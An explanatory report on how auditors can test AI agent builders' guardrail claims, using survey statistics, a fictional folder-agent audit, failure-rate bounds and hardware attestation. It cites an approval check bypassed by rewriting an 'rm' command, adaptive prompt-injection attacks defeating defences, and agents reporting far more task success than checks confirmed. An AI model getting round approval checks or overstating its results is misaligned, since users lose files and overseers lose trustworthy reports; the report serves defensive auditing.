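Some false reports come from people who know the truth. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Redmiles and colleagues list a tendency to shape answers to the perceived audience among the known weaknesses of security surveys. They also note that people have trouble remembering past events and predicting their own behaviour, which can make reports wrong without any intent to mislead.

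These errors are hard to tell apart. The freelancers who said they would have stored passwords securely without being told may have been trying to impress the researchers, or they may have believed it. Nobody seems to have measured how large the bias is among agent builders. They probably overstate their guardrails, since they gain more from claiming one than from hiding one. A builder's report that a guardrail is weak or missing is therefore more credible than a report that it works.

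Researchers often respond by promising anonymity. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) told developers that their answers would be anonymous and analyzed statistically. Anonymity should reduce the fear of embarrassment in front of an employer or a customer, but it doesn't stop people from wanting to think well of their own work. It also makes the gap harder to measure, because researchers can't compare an anonymous answer with the respondent's software.

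As a compromise, a third party could keep the list that links answers to systems and release only the entries selected for audit. Telling participants in advance that auditors will check a random few might also encourage more careful answers, though it would probably cause some people to drop out.

### Correcting a large scan with a small check

An automated scan can cover thousands of cases cheaply but gets some of them wrong. Careful checking by people is more accurate but too slow for thousands of cases. Researchers can combine the two by checking a validation sample, a small random subset of the cases that the scan flagged and of those it passed. The corrected rate is:

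true rate = flagged share × share of flags that are right + unflagged share × share of unflagged cases that are wrong

The study of MCP tools by Shi and colleagues published everything this formula needs. Their detector flagged 11.2% of 17,030 tools, and the hand check found 192 of 200 flags right and five of 200 unflagged tools wrong. The corrected rate is therefore:

0.112 × 192/200 + 0.888 × 5/200 = 0.1075 + 0.0222 ≈ 13.0%

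The correction removes about 76 tools that the detector wrongly flagged and adds about 378 that it missed. The detector was wrong about only one in 40 of the tools it passed, but it passed nearly eight times as many tools as it flagged, so the misses outnumber the false alarms.

This estimate has a margin of error because people checked only 400 tools. If f is the flagged share, a the share of flags that are right and b the share of unflagged cases that are wrong, the standard error is:

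√[f² × a(1 − a)/200 + (1 − f)² × b(1 − b)/200] ≈ 1.0 percentage point

A simple 95% interval runs from 11.0% to 14.9%, but that method is unreliable when one of the counts is as small as five. Combining Wilson intervals for the two shares, which suit small counts better, gives about 11.6% to 15.8%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged tools. Splitting the same amount of checking into 50 flagged and 350 unflagged tools would have reduced the simple interval's margin of error from about 1.9 points to 1.6.

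The interval applies to the tools in this collection. An interval for MCP servers in general would have to be wider, because inconsistent tools cluster on certain servers, so the tools on one server are not independent evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a suitable method for a similar problem. A classifier judged pairs of comments from reviews of the same scientific papers, and the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, with all their pairs, to see how much the result varied. The equivalent for tools would be to resample whole servers.

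By the same numbers, the detector misses more than its published score suggests. In the validation sample, it had flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, a recall of 97.46%. But that sample contained one unflagged tool for every flagged one, whereas the full collection contained almost eight unflagged tools for every flagged one. Across the full collection, the detector caught about 1,831 inconsistent tools and missed about 378, so its recall was about 83%. The published score is correct for the balanced sample, but using it to estimate how many inconsistent tools went undetected in the full collection would give far too low a number.

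### When the Rogan-Gladen formula applies

Sometimes researchers know how often a detector errs on test cases but can't check a random sample of its verdicts. They can then use the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every case were clean, and the denominator corrects for missed cases and for subtracting too many false alarms.

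The formula gives a wrong result if the two rates come from the wrong kind of sample. The tool study's data can be corrected in three ways, all starting from the 11.2% of tools flagged.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen with rates from the balanced sample | 97.5% | 96.1% | 7.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen with rates from artificial examples | 93.9% | 98.6% | 10.6% |
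| Validation sample weighted to match the full collection | – | – | 13.0% |

The 13.0% is the most trustworthy of the three figures. The 7.8% is a mistake, because Shi and colleagues chose the balanced sample according to the detector's verdicts, so the sensitivity and specificity measured on it depend on how many tools of each kind they picked. The artificial examples are a better basis, because the researchers knew which descriptions they had made wrong. But those examples were probably easier than real tools, partly because the consistent ones were selected for their clear descriptions.

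Rogan-Gladen is therefore appropriate when researchers chose the test cases by their true status and the detector makes errors at the same rates in the new population. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the error rates are the same, the formula works even when true cases are much more common in one group than in the other. Researchers could apply this to guardrails by removing the approval check from 100 agents, leaving it in another 100, measuring how well a scanner tells them apart, and then running the scanner on thousands of projects.

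The second condition often fails. Shi and colleagues' detector was weakest on vague descriptions, so its sensitivity would be lower in a marketplace where authors write vaguer descriptions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated comparisons of two AI models whose answers a third model graded. When the grader's error rates differed enough between the two, applying the same correction to both was worse than applying none. In a test with real biology questions, such a comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

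Weak detectors also magnify errors in the flagged share. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.2, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in that share becomes five points in the result. The formula can even give a negative rate when the detector flags fewer cases than its false alarms alone should produce. In the study of scientific reviews, the researchers set such results to zero.

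If a random validation sample is available, using it directly, as the weighted formula does, is usually better than using Rogan-Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Rogan-Gladen with several such direct methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and found that the direct methods gave more precise estimates. Rogan-Gladen seems a particularly poor fit for builders' answers because it would treat a "yes" from a solo developer and a "yes" from a company with a security team as equally reliable.

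### An imagined survey of 500 builders

The same design could measure the gap for guardrails. Suppose researchers ask 500 agent builders whether a person must approve every file deletion, and 400 say yes. They then pick 60 of the 500 at random and audit their agents. Of these 60, 48 had said yes. The auditors check the four conditions in order.

| Condition | Builders who meet it and all earlier ones | Share of the previous row |
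|---|---|---|
| Reported | 48 | – |
| Present | 46 | 96% |
| Switched on | 43 | 93% |
| Complete | 32 | 74% |
| Effective | 30 | 94% |

Results like these invented ones would give every link in the chain a measured value. The values can be multiplied here because they all come from the same agents. Thirty of the 48 reports are right on all four counts, so the gap is 37.5%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 52%. Of the 18 false reports, 11 involved guardrails that missed a route.

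The audit can also correct the survey's overall figure. Suppose one of the 12 audited builders who said no turned out to have a working guardrail, perhaps because the platform supplied it. The share of all 500 agents with a working guardrail would be about 80% × 30/48 + 20% × 1/12, or 52%, compared with the 80% whose builders said yes.

The survey would add little to this estimate because a "yes" is only loosely related to whether the guardrail works. The 60 audits alone would have given the same 52% with a margin of error of about 13 points, and the other 440 answers would only reduce that margin to about 11. Better questions would help more. For example, if builders who could name the enforcement point usually passed the audit and the others usually failed, their answers would be much stronger evidence about the unaudited agents.

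Researchers interested only in the gap could audit 60 builders who said yes and skip the rest. If the gap were around 40%, the margin of error would be about 12 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take roughly 90 audits, and reducing it to five would take about 370. Even if all 60 agents passed, a failure rate of nearly 5% would remain plausible. But 60 audits would be enough to distinguish the small-gap scenario (30%) from the large-gap one (93%).

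Refusals could introduce more error than a small sample. An audit requires access to code and a running system, and some builders will refuse. Suppose 12 of the 48 builders who reported the guardrail refuse, and 24 of the remaining 36 pass. Ignoring the refusals gives a pass rate of 67%, but the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 50%, if all 12 would have failed, to 75%, if all 12 would have passed. Researchers should report that range. Replacing each refuser with a willing builder would restore the sample size but hide the uncertainty caused by the refusals.

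Refusals could bias the result in either direction. *Pushed by Accident* (2022), a study of how developers handle passwords and keys in code, warns that those who agreed to take part could be more or less security-conscious than those who declined. A builder with something to hide might refuse an audit, but so might a bank with strict rules about showing its code to outsiders. Comparing the survey answers of builders who accept an audit with those of builders who refuse would give some indication of the bias. Researchers could also ask for consent to an audit before the survey begins, which would reduce later refusals, but the builders who objected would then be missing from the survey.

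An audit of respondents can't correct for builders who never answered. When researchers emailed 7,000 app developers about privacy labels, only 128 replied, and a survey of agent builders might do no better. If researchers drew the names at random from a registry or marketplace, they would at least know how many people had not responded. Where the code is public, they could also inspect a random sample of non-respondents' projects to see whether guardrails are missing more often than in respondents' projects.

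## How can an audit test a builder's claim against code and behaviour?

An auditor with access to the code and a test copy of the agent can settle most claims about a guardrail. They list every way the agent could take the action the guardrail is meant to block, find out what blocks each one, and then try to make the agent take the action anyway. Automated scans can speed up this work, but they miss too much to replace it. A few tests may be enough for a rule in ordinary code, because it gives the same result every time. A guardrail that relies on a model may need hundreds of trials without a failure before there is good evidence that it works.

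The folder company's lead developer told an interviewer that the agent "asks before deleting anything", and that claim is a good test case. The findings below are fictional but realistic.

### Agree on what the claim means

The developer's sentence doesn't specify what counts as deleting. The auditor and the company therefore agree on a version that a test could prove wrong: in every customer's installation, the agent never causes a file in a shared folder to lose its contents unless a person has approved the loss first. Under this version, overwriting a file counts as deleting it, but moving it to another folder doesn't. They should agree on the wording before testing starts, because a company that has seen bad results has a reason to prefer a narrower one.

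Some claims are too vague to test against code and behaviour. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest four questions for deciding where to enforce a rule. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically? Is there time to intervene? Could records later show what happened? A rule requiring approval before deletion passes all four. A claim that the agent "only deletes files nobody needs" fails the second, because people would disagree about which files those are.

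Researchers often leave their own standards vague too. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent security and safety. In 49, the agent received no safety requirements, and in another 19 it received only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

### Ask the builder for evidence

An interview can cover much of the early part of an audit if the interviewer asks the builder to open the code, setting or log entry that supports each answer. When Dai and colleagues reviewed open-source projects, they similarly required every label to be supported by something visible in the repository.

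| Question | What the developer shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the software stop a deletion? | The approval function in the delete-file tool | Yes |
| When did it last stop one? | A log entry from last week, when a user refused | Yes |
| How do you know customers have it on? | An export of every customer's settings | Yes |
| How else could the agent remove a file? | Nothing, but the developer mentions the shell and offers to check | No |

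The unsupported answer shows the auditor where to look first. The auditor can also ask in the interview whether the company left the shell unprotected on purpose, which the auditor can't learn from the code. Nobody seems to have tested how much this kind of interview improves accuracy. Builders can point to evidence that proves less than it appears to, such as a function the program no longer calls, so the auditor still has to trace the code.

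### Find every route and what blocks it

The auditor works forward from the agent's list of tools and backward from the ways a file can lose its contents, and finds five routes to that loss: the delete-file tool, the shell, the tool for writing files, scripts that run later, and the delete function of a cloud storage service connected through MCP. The auditor then checks each route for an enforcement point and finds one only on the delete-file tool.

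A single tool can offer several ways to perform the same action, and a safety check may not cover them all. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a case in which the coding agent OpenCode requested approval for a plain "rm" command to delete a file outside the project, but not for an equivalent command with the program's name written differently. An auditor who tried only the plain command would have concluded that the check worked.

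The auditor also finds the sentence "Always ask the user before deleting files" in the folder agent's prompt. A model that follows this instruction will ask in the chat before it runs a shell command that deletes files, which may look to a user just like the real approval prompt. Hong and colleagues distinguish confirmation that code requires from confirmation that the model decides to request. To tell which one the agent has, the auditor can send a delete command straight to the harness, without involving the model. If the command runs without an approval prompt, the code does not require confirmation for it.

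Prompt instructions can still make a large difference. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of episodes designed to provoke them when it had not been told the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. But a customer who heard that the agent "asks before deleting anything" would not expect even the lower failure rate.

### Check the settings customers use

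The company exports the settings of all 212 customer installations, and the approval function is on in every one. But in 19 of them, the software has saved a user's choice of "always allow" for a particular folder. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends saving such choices, because users who have to approve the same operation in every session may start approving everything automatically. The feature is reasonable, but the developer's claim doesn't mention it.

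Settings files can mislead an auditor who reads nothing else. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) presents a program that looks for faults in agents' settings files. When it read only those files, 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96% when it also read the accompanying Python code, which contained much of what had seemed to be missing. A settings file can also show a guardrail as enabled when it isn't running, as can happen with Claude Code's sandbox. The auditor should therefore start the test copy with a customer's settings and check which guardrails are running.

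### Try to make the agent delete something

For the behavioural test, the auditor fills a folder with 200 files and gives the agent ordinary requests, such as freeing some disk space. A script answers "no" to every approval request from the agent or the harness, so any lost file is a failure. After each run, a separate program compares the folder with a saved copy.

The auditor tests one route at a time, with the other four disabled, and runs each route 60 times with the approval function off and 60 times with it on. The instruction stays in the prompt throughout, as it would for a customer.

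| Route | Does code require approval? | Runs that lost files, function off | Runs that lost files, function on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-file tool | Yes | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Shell command | No | 9 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Replacing a file's contents | No | 22 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Script that runs later | No | 4 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Cloud storage's delete function | No | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The approval function works on the delete-file tool and makes no clear difference anywhere else. On the other routes, the model usually follows the prompt and asks for approval. It does so least reliably when replacing a file's contents, perhaps because the instruction mentions only "deleting".

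An auditor needs runs with the guardrail off to interpret the runs with it on. Suppose a test causes a loss in only 4 of 60 runs without a guardrail. Then 20 runs with a useless guardrail would all finish without a loss about a quarter of the time.

The auditor compares files because an agent's own account can be badly wrong. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) tested agents on setting up and running software analysis tools. One type of agent reported success in 49% to 98% of its runs, depending on the model, but manual checks confirmed success in only 3% to 23%. Comparing files can still miss delayed actions. If the agent schedules a script to delete files at midnight, a ten-minute test may end before the script runs, so the auditor must either wait or inspect the scheduled jobs.

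### Compare the tests with production logs

The auditor also checks logs, because tests show only what the agent can do, not what it has done for customers. The folder company's file server keeps its own record of deletions, which the auditor compares with the harness's record of approvals. Over 30 days, the agent deleted 4,310 files, and 3,902 of those deletions had a matching approval. Of the other 408 files, 362 were temporary files that the agent had created itself, and 46 belonged to customers.

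The auditor can match the two records only if they share an identifier. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum record for every action that changes something:

- the identity and authority the agent was acting under
- the rule that applied and what it decided
- the state of the system at that moment
- the exact action, including details such as the file or recipient
- any approval or exception
- an identifier for the result in the outside system
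- a link to the full record of the run

The paper derives this list from 24 sources and does not test it in a working system. But each item answers a question an auditor is likely to ask. For example, a log entry that contains only the word "approved" doesn't show who approved the action or what they saw.

Logs are also incomplete. The folder company's server doesn't record overwritten files, so more than 46 customer files may have been lost. A log also can't show a route that the agent hasn't used yet, but it can show how people respond to prompts. Here, users answered half of the prompts in under two seconds, which suggests that many weren't reading them. That doesn't make the developer's claim false, because the agent did ask, but the prompt protects customers less than they might think.

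The auditor can now give a verdict on each of the five meanings of "we have this guardrail".

| Statement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Yes | The developer's interview |
| Present | Yes | The approval function in the delete-file tool |
| Switched on | Yes, with exceptions | All 212 installations have it on, but 19 have a saved "always allow" |
| Complete | No | Four of the five routes have no enforcement point |
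| Effective | Only on the delete-file tool | No losses in 60 runs there, but losses on every other route |

The developer's claim is false as worded. An accurate version would be: "The delete-file tool asks before each deletion unless a user has turned this off for a folder. The agent can also remove files in other ways, sometimes without asking first."

### What automated scans miss

An auditor checking hundreds of agents will want to automate some of the work. Static analysis, in which a program searches code for known patterns without running it, is fast but can miss most of the flaws in an agent. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), established tools found only 14% to 25% of the known flaws in a set of test cases from agent software. The tools' rules mainly cover conventional web applications, not agent components such as skill loaders and permission checks.

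A warning from such a tool may also mean little. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested the code scanner Semgrep on applications written by a DeepSeek model. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the applications that the researchers could exploit. The applications it flagged were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall (38.6% compared with 41.0%).

Both studies covered security flaws in general. A missing approval prompt may be even harder to find with pattern searches, because they detect dangerous code, but the problem here is missing code.

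Language models can read code more flexibly, but their mistakes depend on what they are shown. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) used a model to check 848 possible vulnerabilities that a simpler program had flagged. When the model read a few lines around each one, it caught 90.5% of the real vulnerabilities, and 60.0% of its reports were correct. When it read the whole function, it caught only 63.5% of the real vulnerabilities, and 66.5% of its reports were correct. In the end, the researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand.

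Models seem to check code better when someone has written down exactly what the code should do. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) had a model check ten MCP software kits against 275 clauses of the written specification. About 86% of the problems it reported were real, and it caught about 87% of the real problems in a sample that experts reviewed. Each check cost about 20 cents. This is another reason to agree on a precise claim first, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show that precision explains the better result.

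Scanners can also disagree about the same software. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared security scanners for agent skills and found that the share of skills each one flagged ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%. Some of this spread arose because the scanners covered different marketplaces, so the researchers also looked at 27,111 skills that the same five scanners had checked. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one, and 33 were flagged by all five.

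Many of these flags are probably false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues had a model examine the projects surrounding 2,887 cases that two scanners had rated as serious, and only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that handles passwords may look alarming by itself but make sense in a password manager's repository. However, the model saw only small parts of each project, and an attacker could write a convincing project around a harmful skill. The researchers therefore recommend treating scanner results as alerts that need interpretation.

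### How many clean trials are enough?

A model-based guardrail may handle the same request correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, so an auditor has to estimate its failure rate. If the guardrail fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

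(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "3/n" rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 1%. At the folder company, which deletes about 4,300 files a month, that could mean 43 unapproved deletions a month.

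Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes almost 30,000. A builder who says that a filter "passed all 50 of our tests" has therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 6%. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

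The 60 clean runs on the delete-file tool rule out only failure rates above 5%. But the approval function is ordinary code, so the auditor can also read it and see that every call to the tool prompts the user for approval unless the user has saved an exception. The auditor can't verify a model-based check by reading code, and must rely on the trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and in test sets they often aren't. Suppose an auditor creates 300 trials by writing 25 versions of each of 12 scenarios. A guardrail that handles one version correctly will probably handle similar ones correctly. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur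 notes that using the corrected number this way is only an approximation.

Test results, even from thousands of independent trials, apply to customers' requests only if there is some reason to think the test requests are similar to them. The auditor can provide that reason by drawing the test requests at random from the production logs.

### Attackers adapt and models change

Attackers learn from each failure and repeat whatever works, so testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can greatly understate how often it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. For agents built on one small model, on average, the most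 successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8%.

Auditors should therefore include adaptive attacks, but these count differently under the 3/n rule. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. To run a second, someone would have to start again from scratch.

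Checks in ordinary code may hold up better than defences that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested various defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before sending it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a narrow task, because a filter can search for known secrets more easily than it can recognise a harmful action. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it was still unknown whether rule-based checks on agents' actions would survive strong adaptive attacks.

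Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no one-off test can limit the harm from an attacker who behaves normally until the system passes and then attacks. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after the audit and be able to withdraw approval.

Changing the model or the harness can make old results irrelevant. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an adaptive attack got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests when the model was tested alone, and with 38% to 60% when it ran inside various agent harnesses. A change can also help, as the switch to GPT-5 did for the airline agent. So 300 clean trials with last month's model don't establish an upper limit on this month's failure rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a set of tests based on past failures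 and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt, memory or tool rules change.

### Explicit rules are easier to audit

Builders could avoid many of these statistical problems by writing more of their guardrails as ordinary code. Hong and colleagues studied three agents and found that explicit rules could enforce 93 (74%) of their 126 safety and security requirements. The counts were 42 of 51 for an airline's customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant.

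For 88 of the 93 requirements, the researchers needed only basic checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed more complex methods, such as tracking the order of the agent's actions.

The remaining 33 requirements depended on judgement about matters such as tone, invented facts and whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. Builders can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can check. For example, code can't identify files "nobody needs", so a builder could have it look for files that haven't been opened for two years, which are easy to find.

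Hong and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without strict rules and found no sign that the rules stopped an agent from doing its job, which is a worry many builders have.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without rules in code | Tasks completed with rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
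| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The improvements were statistically significant for the car and medical assistants but not for the airline. A likely reason is that a blocked action returns an error message explaining which rule it broke, so the agent can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

The researchers set the rules to record forbidden actions without blocking them, so they could count how often agents broke the rules when only the prompt contained them. An auditor could use the same method on a test copy to see how often a guardrail would be needed. When the rules blocked these actions, the researchers reported no violations. That result follows from the design rather than from measurement, because the rules reject any tool call that breaks them, and it holds only if the rules are correct and cover every tool.

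The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to coding agents and other general-purpose agents. The three agents in the study had a limited set of tools and no shell, which makes it much easier to cover every route. Also, a language model wrote the medical policy, so a hospital's real requirements might be harder to enforce.

Where explicit rules are possible, they make an auditor's job much easier. If a rule requires approval for refunds above $50, the auditor can read the condition and test refunds of $50 and $50.01. Repeating the test will give the same result, even with a different model. Software can also check the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to translate written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules, and existing Cedar tools flag rules that conflict or have no effect. The auditor would still need to compare the translation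 with the original policy, because a consistent rule can still misstate the policy.

The folder company could fix most of its problems this way. The developer added the shell only to compress and convert files, so two narrow tools could replace it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* considers it more robust to remove a tool from the model's list than to check each use, because the model can't call a tool it doesn't have. Without the shell, the agent also couldn't schedule scripts. The file-writing tool could keep the old version of anything it replaces, and the harness could require approval for the storage service's delete function. The auditor would then have three routes to check instead of five, and a short piece of code would decide what happens on each.

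## How can outsiders check a system whose code they cannot see?

An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a guardrail fails by getting past it, but can rarely show that it covers every route to an action. An auditor usually needs the code to show that, and many companies keep their code private. Special hardware can prove, without revealing the rest of the agent, that a particular guardrail program ran, but it can't show that the guardrail works well. Certificates are supposed to reflect a fuller check, but in two well-studied cases they poorly distinguished safe websites from unsafe ones.

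### What each level of access can show

Suppose a law firm is considering the folder company's agent and wants to check the claim that it "asks before deleting anything". What the firm can find out depends on its access to the agent.

| Statement | Public information only | Test account and logs | Code, settings and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Only if the code is public | Probably, if a prompt appears | Yes |
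| Switched on | No | In the test account | In every installation whose settings the company shares |
| Complete | No | The firm can disprove it but not prove it | Yes, if the auditor finds every route |
| Effective | No | Only on the routes the firm tries | On every route the auditor tests |

Outsiders can seldom get past the first row of the table using public information. Staufer and colleagues relied almost entirely on such information and found nothing for more than half of their safety fields. The study of 40 coding harnesses left about half of its ratings for closed-source products unresolved.

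With a test account, the law firm could run the auditor's deletion test on dummy files, refusing every approval prompt. A single missing file would prove the claim false. If no files went missing, the firm would know only how the system handled the requests it tried. It also couldn't bypass the model to check whether code had required the prompts.

The company might also give test accounts stricter settings than customers get. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this kind of deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. A buyer can reduce this risk by testing the system through an ordinary customer account.

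*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what auditors could learn with deeper access. Its lead author runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
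| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system, with some internal information | Basic failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a partial view of how the system works | Negligence, and test results the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
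| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

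At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so an audit could repeat a builder's honest mistake under the auditor's name. If the folder company's lead developer told the auditors that every deletion needs approval, they might test the delete-file tool, see an approval prompt and agree. At the second level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the peak of existing practice and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. The top two levels needed technology that wasn't ready.

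For checking guardrails, access to the harness often matters more than access to the model, though much of the debate concerns the model. An auditor with full access to the folder agent's model, including the numbers it learned in training, could not tell from it that the shell tool lacks an approval prompt. The auditor would need the source code, settings and logs. Brundage and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and report that outside evaluators rarely got it.

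Even an auditor with deep access can examine the wrong thing. A company may run several versions of an agent, including some made for particular customers, and a small settings change can invalidate an audit's findings. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole system. They say companies have also changed models partway through a test without telling the evaluators.

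Staff with full access also miss things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. The law firm's record of missing files could therefore be useful even to an auditor who had read all the code.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for builders to prove that they run a guardrail while keeping their agent private. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran there. The process has six steps:

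1. The builder puts a publicly available guardrail inside a wrapper program, whose code is also public. The wrapper controls everything that goes into and out of the agent, including tool calls where necessary.
2. The builder loads the wrapper into the protected area. The hardware computes a measurement of it, *m*, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The builder loads the private agent, including its prompts. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its design stays secret.
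4. A user sends a request, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response, *r*.
5. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and a second fingerprint, Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the document to this request and this response.
6. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that *m* matches the public code, and that the second fingerprint matches the messages they sent and received.

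Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud service. They then tried to cheat 210 times by changing the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response, and the user's check caught every attempt.

The protection slowed the agent by 34% on average. The reported figures add up to about 3.5 seconds for a chat response with a safety filter, instead of 2.5, and about 23 seconds for a response with a fact-checker, instead of 18. Signing took only a tenth of a second. Hosting cost 18.5 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour, or about $140 a month, so the price shouldn't deter many companies.

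The guardrails themselves made many errors. The safety filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The fact-checker, Loki, caught 81% of false answers, but 29% of the answers it flagged were true. A user could therefore hold a valid proof that a response had passed through a filter that misses nearly half of unsafe messages. Better filters exist, but the proof would look equally valid with a bad one. Jin and colleagues warn builders not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

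Publishing the guardrail's code also helps dishonest builders, who can experiment until they find harmful responses that it lets through. An agent that can run any command inside the protected area might also tamper with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the builder add private prompts but not private code. That would be safer, but it would rule out many agents whose builders have written their own software.

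Users still have to trust the company that runs the hardware, and sometimes other parties. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The attestation showed that the wrapper was programmed to call that service, but not what the service did with the message.

For the folder company, a valid proof would show that the approval function was present and switched on during one exchange. Unlike a one-time settings check, the proof can be renewed with every response. It wouldn't show that the function covers the shell. But the wrapper is public, so the law firm could hire someone to read it and see which tool calls it intercepts, without seeing the company's private code.

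### Certificates that did not separate safe sites from unsafe ones

In the 2000s, websites could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated tests looked for spam, spyware and scams.

| Group | Sites | Share SiteAdvisor found untrustworthy |
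|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme | 287 | 1.0% |

A certificate should increase a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe the two figures were about 0.17% and 0.38%, the reverse of the order a reliable seal would produce. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have a lot to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It also charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

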